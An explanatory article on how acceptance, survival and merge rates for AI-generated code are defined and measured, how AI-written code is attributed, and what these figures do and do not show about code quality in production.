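# How often AI-generated code is accepted, rewritten or discarded, and what that says about the code reaching production

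## What the different acceptance rates count

Software developers accept some of the code that language models write as it is, change some and discard the rest. People call the share that developers keep the acceptance rate, but they use the term for several different fractions. Strictly, it is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. People also use it loosely for the share of lines that a developer saved, or the share of finished changes that a project accepted.

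Software companies quote these rates to show that a tool is useful, and researchers use them to study how well models do on real work. It is much harder to infer from them how good the code in running software is, though some readers do. Following a piece of code from the model to the product helps show why.

### From the editor to the running product

As a developer types in a code editor, an autocomplete tool suggests a continuation, usually in grey text ahead of the cursor. The suggestion may be half a line or a whole function. The developer presses a key to accept it, or ignores it and keeps typing. A count of acceptances still includes the suggestion if the developer rewrites or deletes the code a minute later.

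A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and works through a task over many steps. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of such work from developers who had agreed to have their work logged. In each session, the user's prompts alternate with the agent's responses. Code can be lost when the agent overwrites its own earlier lines, typically because the user objected to them, or when the user edits or deletes lines by hand or abandons the whole session. A session may also produce no code, since the most common specific request in these logs was for help understanding existing code.

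When developers are satisfied with their changes, they save them as a commit, and a project's history is made up of these commits. Code that a developer discards before committing does not appear in that history, so researchers who have only the project's public record cannot count it. This is why Baumann and colleagues needed session logs.

Developers usually commit to a branch, a parallel copy of the project where unfinished work doesn't affect others. To bring the branch into the main code, they open a pull request, which may contain one commit or many. The glossary of GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source software, defines a pull request as a set of proposed changes that a project's collaborators accept or reject. Automated checks build the software and run its tests, and in code review other developers read the changes, comment on them, and approve them or ask for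 more work. The code can still change at this stage, because the author may add commits in reply to comments and a reviewer may correct something directly. Somebody then either merges the pull request, which puts its changes into the main code, or closes it without merging, which researchers call a rejection. Many other pull requests stay open, neither merged nor rejected.

Not every project requires code review before merging. GitHub lets a project require at least one approval before anyone changes a protected branch, but the project has to turn this rule on. Otherwise, developers can merge their own code without anyone else reviewing it.

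Production means the software that people are running, and merged code may not have reached it yet. Many web services start running merged code within minutes, but some projects collect merged changes into a release, a packaged version that users install, which may take weeks to appear. Most studies follow code only until it is merged, because public records show merges clearly but contain very little about what is running.

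Developers can also remove or change code after it is merged. A revert is a commit that undoes a merged change, and GitHub has a button that opens a new pull request to do this. More often, developers change or delete individual lines during other work. This is usually called churn when it happens soon after the lines were written.

### One piece of work, several rates

In this invented example, a developer asks an agent for a new feature. The agent writes 1,000 lines and overwrites 100 of them itself, leaving a net output of 900. The developer deletes 300 more, commits the remaining 600, and submits them in a single pull request. Review removes 60 lines, and the project merges the other 540. Over the next 30 days, other commits change 54 of the merged lines.

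| Fraction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Committed lines, of all lines the agent wrote | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| Committed lines, of the agent's net output | 600 ÷ 900 | 67% |
| Merged lines, of lines submitted for review | 540 ÷ 600 | 90% |
| Merged pull requests, of pull requests opened | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |
| Merged lines, of all lines the agent wrote | 540 ÷ 1,000 | 54% |
| Merged lines unmodified after 30 days, of merged lines | 486 ÷ 540 | 90% |

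Every figure in the table is correct, and any of them could appear under a headline about how much AI code developers accept. Two of them are 90% but measure unrelated things. One is the share of lines a reviewer approved, and the other is the share of merged lines that were still unchanged a month later.

The difference between 60% and 67% comes entirely from the 100 lines that the agent overwrote. Both figures measure commit survival, the share of agent-written lines that end up in the user's commit. Baumann and colleagues report both measures. Their "coding efficiency" is the fraction of all lines written, including those the agent later overwrote, while their "code survival rate" is the fraction of net output, which excludes them. Someone who pays for every line the model produces would want coding efficiency, while someone who wants to know how much of a finished draft people keep would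 want the code survival rate.

Small changes to the story affect the rates differently. Suppose the agent has also opened a two-line pull request that nobody has reviewed yet. The merge rate is still 100% among closed pull requests, but it falls to 50% among all pull requests. The merged share of submitted lines hardly changes, because 540 of 602 is still 90%. Suppose instead that the developer had abandoned all 500 lines from an earlier session because they disliked them. Commit survival over all lines written would drop from 60% to 40%. In the data of Baumann and colleagues it would stay at 60%, because their logs become public only along with a commit. They warn that this probably makes the agents look better than they are.

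Even a single product can report several of these numbers. Anthropic's dashboard for its agent Claude Code shows a "suggestion accept rate", which is the share of the agent's edits that users accept, and a count of "lines of code accepted", which includes lines that are later deleted. It also counts lines in merged pull requests. If the developer in the example had approved every edit, the dashboard would show an accept rate of 100% and 1,000 accepted lines. Its count of merged lines would be 540 at most, and probably lower, because it excludes near-empty lines and code that developers have substantially rewritten.

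An acceptance rate means little without its unit (suggestion, line or pull request), its denominator and, for merged code, how long the code was tracked. The choice of method can also change the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed one body of merged code in 88 ways, and whether code from the agent Devin seemed to need changing sooner than human code depended on the method.

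### Which rate suits which tool

AI coding tools have come in three generations, and each hands its work to a person at a different point. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, date the start of widely used autocomplete to June 2022, when GitHub launched its Copilot assistant. Agents that work beside the developer arrived in early 2025. The developer watches their edits as they happen and decides what to commit. Agents that work alone soon followed, including one GitHub introduced in May 2025. A developer assigns it a task, and it works on a remote machine until it has a pull request ready for review.

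The acceptance rate in the strict sense works well enough for autocomplete, since the tool makes separate suggestions and the developer either accepts each one or doesn't. A merge rate would be useless because the accepted suggestions are mixed with lines the developer typed, and no pull request is the tool's own.

The strict acceptance rate does not work for agents. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* documentation states that its agent does not follow a "suggest then accept" flow, and that GitHub leaves the agent's file edits out of its counts of suggested lines. The page's sample record of agent edits has 345 instances of generated code, 2,342 added lines and no acceptances. Dividing acceptances by generations would give 0% for code that is already in the developer's files. If a company mixed such records with autocomplete data, its overall acceptance rate would fall as its developers moved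 to agents, whatever they thought of the code.

Commit survival is the better measure for an agent that works beside the developer, because a person who has watched the work decides at the commit what to keep. It is not informative for an agent that works alone, because such an agent makes its own commits and nearly all of its finished lines are committed without anybody having judged them. The earliest human decision on record is then whether to merge the pull request, so the merge rate is the natural measure, preferably together with a count of what reviewers changed before merging. Post-merge survival, the share of merged lines still unmodified after a given time, can in principle be used for all three generations if one can tell which lines a model wrote.

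Demirer and colleagues point out that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work as either kind of agent, depending on how large a task the developer hands over and how closely they supervise it. A published acceptance rate for Claude Code may therefore mix two quite different kinds of human decision.

### Why developers reject code

Reviewers sometimes reject code because it fails its tests or doesn't match its description. These are the rejections that bear directly on quality.

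In other cases the model misjudged what the person wanted. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a pull request meant to make a program faster. The project's maintainers found it technically correct but closed it because it didn't address the bottlenecks that mattered. Whether the agent is at fault depends on the instructions. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counts solving the wrong problem as an incorrect implementation if the task description was correct. But Baumann and colleagues found a class of users who specify little and leave the decisions to the agent, and in their case a mismatch is hard to blame on the code. Developers had similar problems before agents. In *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (2023), which covered 410 developers, the main reasons for not using the tools were output that missed certain requirements and difficulty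 steering the tool towards the desired output.

Users also discard code because they change their minds. One user in the *SWE-chat* logs asked an agent to hide a command, then decided to remove the command altogether, which made the code for hiding it useless however well it was written. Pull requests can also become unnecessary when another developer solves the problem first or the project changes direction. A few were never meant to be merged. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) quotes an author who had opened one as "just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this".

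Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests from agents. They found clear failures by the agent in 35.7%, such as failing tests or a reviewer's remark that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and they could find no reason for the remaining 33.1%. The share of failures could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 69%, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were also failures. Reading the pull requests more carefully would not narrow this range, because the people who closed the unexplained ones did not write down why.

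*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers only bug fixes, where one would expect technical reasons to dominate. Of 306 rejected fixes, 151 had no clear reason for rejection. Among the 155 with a clear reason, 53 had problems with the implementation or with tests and builds, and 76 were no longer relevant, mostly because they had been inactive for a while or another change had replaced them. In the other 26, the agent had crashed, hit a usage limit or otherwise failed to do the job. These categories are uncertain, since two people labelled the cases independently and disagreed on 93 of them. Inactivity is particularly hard to interpret, because a reviewer who never replies may be busy or may have glanced at the code and decided it was not worth an answer.

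Whether a suggestion is accepted depends partly on things other than the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) compared accepted autocomplete suggestions with rejected ones and found that the accepted ones came from developers and projects with a record of accepting more, and from people with older versions of their editor.

### How much flawed code gets through

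Whether code was accepted or rejected doesn't reliably show whether it is sound, so judging what reaches production requires a separate standard. Here, lower-quality code means code with a defect, a security flaw or a maintenance problem that a careful maintainer would have sent back. That includes a security hole that a hurried reviewer approved, but not a sound change that a project no longer needs. Careful maintainers will sometimes disagree, particularly about whether code is too hard to maintain. Researchers can't apply this standard by hand to millions of lines, so they use substitutes such as later bug fixes, reverts and warnings from automated scanners, each of which catches some of the flaws and raises some false alarms.

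To estimate how much flawed code reaches production, readers need to know how much code the models write, what share of it people keep, and how good the kept code is.

flawed lines merged = lines written × share merged × share of merged lines that are flawed

In the invented example, if 2% of the 540 merged lines are flawed, about 11 flawed lines enter the main code. If a stricter colleague merges only 30% of the 10,000 lines an agent writes, and 1% of those merged lines are flawed, 30 flawed lines enter the main code. That is nearly three times as many, despite the lower acceptance rate and the cleaner code.

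## Telling which code an AI wrote and how large its share is

Once a developer accepts an AI suggestion, it looks like any other text in the file. The commit records who saved the change, but usually not whether a person or a model wrote each line. Anyone who wants to measure commit survival, post-merge survival or defects in AI code therefore has to solve this problem of attribution first.

### Records from the developer's tools

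The maker of an autocomplete tool can log every suggestion that users accept. These logs, called editor telemetry, are the best evidence of autocomplete use because a project's history doesn't show which code came from accepted suggestions, but outsiders rarely have them. Meta, which built its own assistant, CodeCompose, reported that developers accepted 22% of its suggestions and that the tool wrote 8% of the company's code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, cite this as an example of what a company can measure when it controls the tool. Telemetry can overcount AI code by including text that developers later rewrite, and it misses code that they get from a second tool or paste in from a chat window.

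Logs of agent sessions are more informative because they contain the text of each edit. An analyst can compare the edits with the commit that followed and attribute each committed line. Baumann and colleagues did this for *SWE-chat* and found that agents had written 55% of the committed lines. The result depends on how close a match is required. If a developer renames a variable throughout the agent's code, a strict comparison counts those lines as human, while a loose one credits the agent with the developer's changes. Lines from any tool outside the log also count as human. Few outsiders can get these logs. OpenAI's Codex records its prompts and commands and links to the record from the pull request, but the public cannot open the link.

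### Traces in a project's history

Researchers who study thousands of projects have to rely on the public traces that agents leave. Claude Code by default adds a line to the commit message that names Claude as co-author. In October 2025, a GitHub search by Robbes and colleagues found about 2.7 million commits with Claude Code's address. It found only 305 with Codex's address, but about 2.1 million matches for the branch names that Codex uses in its pull requests. Searching only for addresses in commits would therefore have missed nearly all of Codex's work, while searching only pull requests would have missed much of Claude Code's, because opening them became part of its workflow only on 29 September 2025.

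Pull-request metadata (the branch name, the labels and the account that opened the request) fills some of these gaps, and its flags are usually correct. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) checked about 400 flagged commits and 400 flagged pull requests by hand in *Agentic Much?*, an adoption study of 128,018 projects. They found eight clear false alarms among the commits and one among the pull requests.

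A marker shows that an agent took part, but not how much it wrote. The developer may have heavily edited a marked commit. The problem is worse with pull requests, because the study treats all commits by the author of a flagged pull request as AI-assisted. Many projects also "squash" a pull request's commits into one, which then counts as AI-assisted even if a person wrote most of it.

Missing markers probably cause larger errors, and they make the AI share look too small. Developers can turn off Claude Code's signature with one setting. Some tell their agents never to sign commits, and others commit the agent's code themselves. In each case, researchers count the code as human. Robbes and colleagues could not trace any commits to an agent in 39% of the 15,467 projects whose files referred to one. Some of these projects may have stopped using agents, but a lack of traceable commits is weak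 evidence of that. The researchers looked at 500 projects in which the traceable share of commits had dropped to zero, and half had added or updated files for their agents after the drop.

Unsigned AI code also distorts comparisons between AI and human code, because it is counted as human. Suppose 4% of AI lines and 2% of human lines are flawed. If a third of the lines labelled human are really unsigned AI lines with the same 4% flaw rate, the apparent human rate rises to 2.7%, and AI lines seem only 1.5 times as likely to be flawed, rather than twice as likely.

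In their guide to mining agent traces, Robbes and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of trace and looking for signs that a project hides them, such as a setting that disables signatures. Researchers who cannot cover every agent can focus on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot, which accounted for more than 80% of use. Robbes and colleagues also recommend repeating studies and updating the lists of traces, because the meaning of a trace can change. For example, a file named AGENTS.md used to indicate Codex, but dozens of agents now read it.

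### How many projects use agents

With these methods, Robbes and colleagues estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025. In a later study, they put the share at 22 to 29% on 21 February 2026. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since they also expanded the list of agents they track.

The lower end of the February range counts projects with visible signs of agent use. 15,467 projects had references to agents in their files, and another 12,951 showed agent use only in their commits or pull requests, which makes 28,418 projects, or 22.2%. The upper end is an estimate that also includes agent use that commits don't reveal. Among the projects with references in their files, commits revealed agents in only 61%. If commits reveal the same fraction of users elsewhere, the 12,951 projects represent about 21,220, and the total rises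 to 28.7%. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation, because nobody can check how often commits fail to reveal agents in projects without such references.

Both figures count projects that adopted an agent, not how much of their code it wrote, and a single signed commit was enough for a project to count. Among projects that had both agent files and traceable commits, and at least ten commits since adopting an agent, only 24% had AI assistance in more than a fifth of their commits. The sample excluded projects that were small, inactive or private. Robbes and colleagues expect companies to use agents more than open-source volunteers do, partly because employers pay for them.

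### Guessing from the code itself

Statistical detectors need no markers. Most run a text through a language model and measure how predictable each token (a word or piece of a word) is. Models tend to choose likely tokens, so very predictable text looks machine-written. DetectCodeGPT, a detector made for code, also changes stylistic details and measures how much less predictable the code becomes, since the drop tends to be larger for machine-written text. The user then has to pick a threshold above which code counts as AI-written.

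Picking a detection threshold is difficult because the best one varies between datasets and real projects have no labels to test it against. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, applied detectors to eight active projects and found that the share of code flagged as AI-written fell between 2021 and 2025, even though AI coding tools went from a novelty to everyday use in those years. The detectors were probably responding to something other than authorship, although these eight projects could be exceptions. Much of the flagged code was in tests, which are often repetitive whoever writes them. Detectors can flag human-written code and miss AI-written code, and without labels nobody can measure how often they do either.

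### Asking developers

Asking developers can reveal the autocomplete suggestions, chat answers and unsigned commits that other methods miss. But developers answer from memory, and they may be poor judges of what AI did for them. Robbes and colleagues describe an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers using early-2025 tools believed that AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, when it had added 19%. That experiment measured time, and developers could either overestimate or underestimate the share of code that AI wrote.

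The form of a survey question also affects the estimated share of AI-written code. The software company JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the last month fell into each of three categories. According to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), agents had fully generated 47% on average, and developers had written 38% with some AI assistance and 27% without any. These averages add up to 112%. Respondents chose ranges such as 1–20% or 81–99%, and JetBrains used the midpoints. It would therefore count someone whose true answers were 90%, 5% and 5% as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, or 111% in total. Scaling the averages down to add up to 100% gives about 42% for code that agents wrote entirely and 76% for code that involved AI at all.

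Surveys like this one average over developers, not lines. If one developer produces 1,000 lines of which agents write 90%, and another produces 100 lines of which agents write 10%, the survey average is 50%, but agents wrote 83% of the code. If heavy users of agents also produce more code, the survey average underestimates the share of lines that agents write. Counting commits can lead to the same underestimate when AI-assisted commits are larger. In the February data, the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines, and the median human commit added 11.

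### Four published shares

| Source of the figure | Share | What counts as AI code | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | Code that AI generated and engineers approved | New code at Google |
| DX, first quarter of 2026 | 27.4% | Code that developers believe AI wrote | Their merged code, at over 500 organisations |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | 47% | Code that agents fully generated | Code that developers produced for work in the last month |
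| Sonar, for 2025 | 42% | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted | Code that respondents committed or contributed |

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April that 75% of the company's new code is AI-generated. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share at 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025. People often quote a figure of 30% from DX, a firm that measures developer productivity. Reock (2026), in *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, gives the mean share of merged code as 27.4%, up from 22% the quarter before, and 30.8% among developers who use AI daily. DX relied on developers' own estimates and planned to compare them later with data from version control. Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75%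 of Its New Code* (2026) compares Sonar's result with Google's and notes that the two cover different work.

The four figures can all be right. Google is a single company that builds its own models, while the surveys average over people with very different habits. JetBrains classed 31% of its respondents as "agentic coders", and agents wrote 84% of the code in that group, which is more than Google reports. The share also depends on the stage at which code is counted. If developers produce 470 lines with agents and 530 in other ways, and 60% of the agent lines and all the others reach the main code, the AI share falls from 47% to 35%. DX also collected its answers months before JetBrains did, while use was rising. These differences don't confirm any of the figures, but they are reasons not to put 27% and 47% on one chart and call the difference growth.

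Google reports the share of new code that comes from AI, which is easy to misread as an acceptance rate. The share doesn't reflect how much AI code engineers discard. If 750 of 1,000 new lines come from AI, it is 75% whether the model wrote 800 lines in total or 8,000. We also can't tell how much engineers edit. Google's wording has barely changed since 2024, when Futurism quoted Pichai as saying that AI generated over a quarter of new code, "then reviewed and accepted by engineers". If a model drafts 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 40 of them before approving the result, that description fits whether Google counts 100 AI lines or 60. It fits equally well if the engineer changes nothing.

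By October 2026, Pichai was saying that the share of AI-written code had lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). A share near 100% would indicate little about either, but estimating how much flawed code reaches production still requires knowing how much code AI writes.

### Choosing an attribution method

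1. Decide what unit the rate needs. A merge rate requires knowing only which pull requests came from an agent, whereas post-merge survival requires attribution line by line.
2. If you control the developers' tools, keep the text of every suggestion and agent edit, and compare it with the code that was eventually merged. State how close a match has to be.
3. If you have only the project's history, combine commit signatures with pull-request metadata. Call the remaining code "unmarked", not "human".
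4. If you need human code for comparison, take some from before June 2022, when widely used autocomplete arrived. Allow for its age, because older code has had more time to change.
5. Check a sample by hand, including unmarked code, and ask its authors how they wrote it. Checking only the flagged code cannot reveal what the method missed.
6. Use a survey where AI leaves no trace, and ask about a specific recent change if you can. Use a detector only after testing it on code of known origin from the same project and period.
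7. Report a range. The marked code, less any human lines in it, gives the lower end, and a correction for the unmarked AI code found in step 5 gives the upper end.

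## Measuring how often inline suggestions are accepted and edited

Editor telemetry records what developers do with each inline suggestion, but companies have different rules for what counts as showing a suggestion and what counts as rejecting one.

### From keystrokes to a rate

While a developer types, the editor repeatedly requests completions from a model. Many are never shown, for example because the developer has moved on before the completion is ready. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 31% of generated completions at the toolmaker JetBrains appeared on screen.

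The log marks a suggestion as shown when it appears, accepted if the developer presses Tab, and dismissed if they press Escape. Some logs also record how much of an accepted suggestion the developer took. If the developer types over the suggestion instead, GitHub Copilot counts it as ignored, which *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) defines as neither accepted nor dismissed.

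Ignored suggestions are hard to interpret because the developer may not have looked, may have disliked the code, or may have typed out exactly what the tool suggested. Ignored suggestions also far outnumber dismissals. In a recent Copilot experiment, developers explicitly dismissed about 2% of the suggestions that appeared as grey text. JetBrains uses a broader category, cancellation, which includes mouse clicks and cursor movements because these may also signal annoyance.

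The usual formula leaves all these distinctions aside:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

Some companies and researchers use a narrower denominator. Meta's rate, in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), covers only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that developers had a chance to read them. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) divides accepted suggestions by accepted plus rejected ones, which matches the usual formula only if every ignored suggestion counts as a rejection. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions, and developers accept 30, dismiss 5 and ignore 65. The acceptance rate is 30% if all 100 count. Leaving out 20 ignored suggestions that disappeared too quickly to read raises it to 38%, and leaving out all 65 ignored suggestions raises it to 86%.

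A retention rate follows the code beyond the moment of acceptance:

retention rate = accepted characters still in the file after a set time ÷ characters accepted

At Google, 54% of the characters from standard code completion were still there after 30 minutes, compared with 58% for a feature that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings (*Smart Paste*, 2025). Google also uses code survival to compare models. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test with 29,000 Google developers, in which adapting a model to the company's own code raised the survival of its output by about 17%. The equivalent measure for coding agents is commit survival, which covers a longer part of the work.

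Retention depends heavily on the unit of measurement. If a developer accepts ten suggestions of 100 characters each and then changes 10 characters in every one, retention is 90% by characters but 0% by whole suggestions, because none is unchanged. If the measure tolerates small edits, retention is 100%. The code completion service Ansible Lightspeed uses a tolerant measure, which counts a suggestion as accepted only if users then edit less than half of it. This requirement lowered its acceptance rate from 65.9% to 49.1%, according to *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024).

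Copilot's current measure, "accepted and retained characters", counts the characters kept per user after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes. Because it is a count rather than a rate, longer suggestions can raise it even if developers keep the same fraction of each one.

### The early figures

The best-known acceptance rate is 27%, often reported as about 30%. It comes from *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* by Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022). The researchers, who worked at GitHub, matched survey answers from 2,047 users of Copilot's free preview with four weeks of those users' logs. The averages per user show how much is lost at each step.

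| Event | Average per user | Share of suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Moment when a suggestion might have been appropriate | 13,085 | n/a |
| Suggestion shown | 1,872 | 100% |
| Accepted | 504 | 27% |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 20% |
| Accepted and unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 18% |
| Accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 13% |

"Mostly unchanged" means the edits amount to less than a third of the suggestion's length. Developers had altered more than half of the accepted suggestions within ten minutes, but only about a quarter of them substantially.

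Even 27% was a little high for Copilot users as a whole, because survey respondents accepted a larger share of suggestions than other users did. Among all US users, the rate was 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% on weekends. Meta's rate a year later was similar, at 22%, although its rule about display time should have raised that figure slightly.

These numbers date from when Copilot ran on a version of GPT-3. Yet de Moor and colleagues reported, in data published in January 2026, that developers accepted 31% of the completions JetBrains showed them. The products differ, so the two rates don't establish a trend, and we can't tell from them how much models improved in between.

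### What separates accepted suggestions from rejected ones

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* uses six months of logs from 113 developers on 12 projects, supplied by a large technology company. The logs contain about 66,000 interactions (the paper gives both 66,329 and 66,239). The researchers compared accepted and rejected suggestions on more than 50 characteristics, and counted a difference only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

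Developers accepted roughly 10% of the suggestions in the test data, which was the most recent fifth of the logs. This is an estimate calculated from the test results of a program that the researchers trained to predict acceptance. The program made the wrong prediction for 2.7% of the suggestions. It missed 13.6% of the accepted ones, and 14.2% of the acceptances it predicted did not happen.

That is far below 27%, possibly because the researchers calculate each developer's past acceptance ratio out of all the suggestions the model generated. At JetBrains, 31% of completions reached the screen and developers accepted 31% of those, so the ratio calculated this way would also be about 10%.

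Accepted and rejected suggestions also differed in several averages besides the developer's and the project's record of accepting suggestions. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers whose recent suggestions had been longer, slower to appear and further apart, and to projects with less code before the cursor. The researchers conclude that developers care more about quality than speed and will wait for a better suggestion. The evidence for this is weak, because these are averages over a developer's past week, while the length of the individual suggestion and the time it took to generate made no notable difference.

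Of the 17 characteristics of the suggestion and its context, only the editor version mattered. The company attributes the lower acceptance in newer versions to its model having learned from older code, which made it less suited to newer libraries. None of the 17 characteristics captured whether the code was correct or did what the developer wanted, so the study cannot show that quality is unimportant. It does show that a company's acceptance rate depends on who uses the tool. If a team that accepts 40% of its suggestions is joined by a team that sees just as many but accepts 10%, the overall rate drops to 25%, although the tool is the same.

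### Raising the rate without better code

Toolmakers can raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose a model generates 100 suggestions, of which developers would accept 30. The toolmaker hides the 50 with the lowest confidence scores, including 5 that developers would have accepted. Developers then accept 25 of the 50 they see. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, even though the model generates the same code and developers accept fewer suggestions.

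De Moor and colleagues observed something similar when JetBrains tested a filter on users of three programming languages. The acceptance rate rose by 33% to 48% in relative terms, so a rate of 31% would become 41 to 46%. The share of all code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14%. This fall was not statistically significant, with only 157 to 278 users per language, but it was similar in all three languages.

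Hiding suggestions can still be good for developers, because unwanted ones interrupt them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trains its model to make this trade. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

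0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. By this scoring, the filter in the example is an improvement. Showing all 100 suggestions earns 5 points, and showing only 50 earns 12.5.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two changes gives only about 1% more accepted suggestions. Developers benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions without losing useful ones, but a reader who saw only the 28% figure might think developers were accepting far more code.

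Toolmakers can also raise the acceptance rate by making suggestions shorter. Ziegler and colleagues warned that cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other would probably turn one acceptance into two. In the example with 100 suggestions, developers would accept 60 halves and reject 70, so the rate would rise from 30% to 46% even though they accepted the same code.

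Copilot's developers originally tuned it for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. They began to optimise for retained characters as well. That measure can favour long suggestions instead, and an early version of the retrained model produced overlong completions with too many comments.

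Two of Copilot's 2026 experiments had effects that did not show up in acceptance counts. In one, the team replaced two models with a single model and left the editor unchanged. Accepted suggestions per user barely changed, but accepted characters still present after 30 seconds fell by 13%, though shorter suggestions could explain some of that drop. In the other, the team kept the model but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again in a different form. Dismissals fell by 22%, with no significant change in acceptances. Anyone who publishes an acceptance rate should therefore also report the number of suggestions shown and accepted per developer, and how much of the accepted code remained.

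### What developers do with accepted code

In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed completions for longer. Their dataset, DECODE, comes from an extension for the VS Code editor that offered completions from 20 models and saved a copy of the file whenever the developer paused for a second. From these copies, the researchers reconstructed what 1,141 developers did with 5,831 accepted completions, in 53,614 edits. About three quarters of the edits were in Python.

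Developers made most of their changes soon after accepting. They abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. When the first edit only customised the code, the next edit removed it in 23% of cases.

Most completions ended up either nearly intact or nearly gone. Liang and colleagues show this split in a chart without giving percentages, but when they prepared data for training models, they excluded completions of which nothing remained at the end. That left 4,710 of the 5,831, so about 19% had disappeared completely. This is lower than the 31%, perhaps because some developers commented out the code they abandoned, which keeps it in the file but stops it from running, or later restored it. Developers who kept a completion often added little to it. In 36% of cases, less than 5% of the final code was the developer's own addition.

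The researchers also had a language model sort the edits into four types. It agreed with human raters on 94% of a sample.

| Type of edit | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% | Adding a method or changing the logic |
| Improving code quality | 14% | Fixing a syntax error or adding a comment |
| Customising | 10% | Renaming a variable or changing a printed message |
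| Removing the completion | 9% | Deleting it or commenting it out |

The shares add up to 89%. The model could also label code as unchanged, which may account for the rest.

The 9% is compatible with the 31% because the two figures count different things. Removing a completion takes one edit, while building on it can take dozens, so completions that developers kept working on account for most of the table. The 14% also doesn't measure how much of the code was faulty, because the table groups correcting a wrong condition with adding a new feature, since both change what the code does.

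The researchers searched for files that were likely to contain edits, so the sample underrepresents completions that developers accepted and never changed, and the 31% is probably too high for accepted completions in general. They began with 4,110 developers who had accepted completions and ended with 1,141. They also dropped later versions that no longer resembled the original, unless the code was gone completely. This removes some heavily rewritten code and may make the split between intact and deleted code look sharper than it was. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers may well keep more of the code that current models write.

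In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (2025), Nam, Omran and colleagues studied a Google feature called Transform Code. The developer selects some code, types an instruction such as "simplify this", and accepts or discards the edit the model proposes. The logs cover four weeks in early 2025 and developers who used the feature at least 24 times. After accepting an edit, developers most often went on to delete (32.9%) or type (28.7%) something. These add up to the 62% that people cite as the share of accepted edits that developers then changed by hand.

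The 62% excludes accepted edits that nobody touched soon afterwards, because Nam and colleagues counted a next action only if it came within ten minutes and in the same part of the code. If developers accepted 1,000 edits and returned to 500 of them within ten minutes, 62% would mean they edited 310 by hand, or 31% of everything they accepted.

Some of those 310 would not be corrections either. Developers also went on to type or delete in 54% of the counted cases after rejecting an edit, when there was no new AI code to correct. Much of the 62% may therefore be people carrying on with their work. In 11.9% of cases they asked Transform Code for another edit in the same place, which is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction, although even this could be the next step of the task.

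### Usefulness and quality

The main objection to all these measures is that developers accept what is useful to them, which may not be good code. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a flawed suggestion can be a better starting point than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. A rejected suggestion can be useful too. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion that reminds the developer of a function's name but gets its arguments wrong.

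The acceptance rate was loosely related to how productive developers felt. Ziegler and colleagues compared a range of measures from the logs with developers' responses to statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". The acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the combined responses, but at 0.24 it accounted for only about 6% of the variation between people. Developers can also misjudge their productivity, as they did in the experiment by Becker and colleagues.

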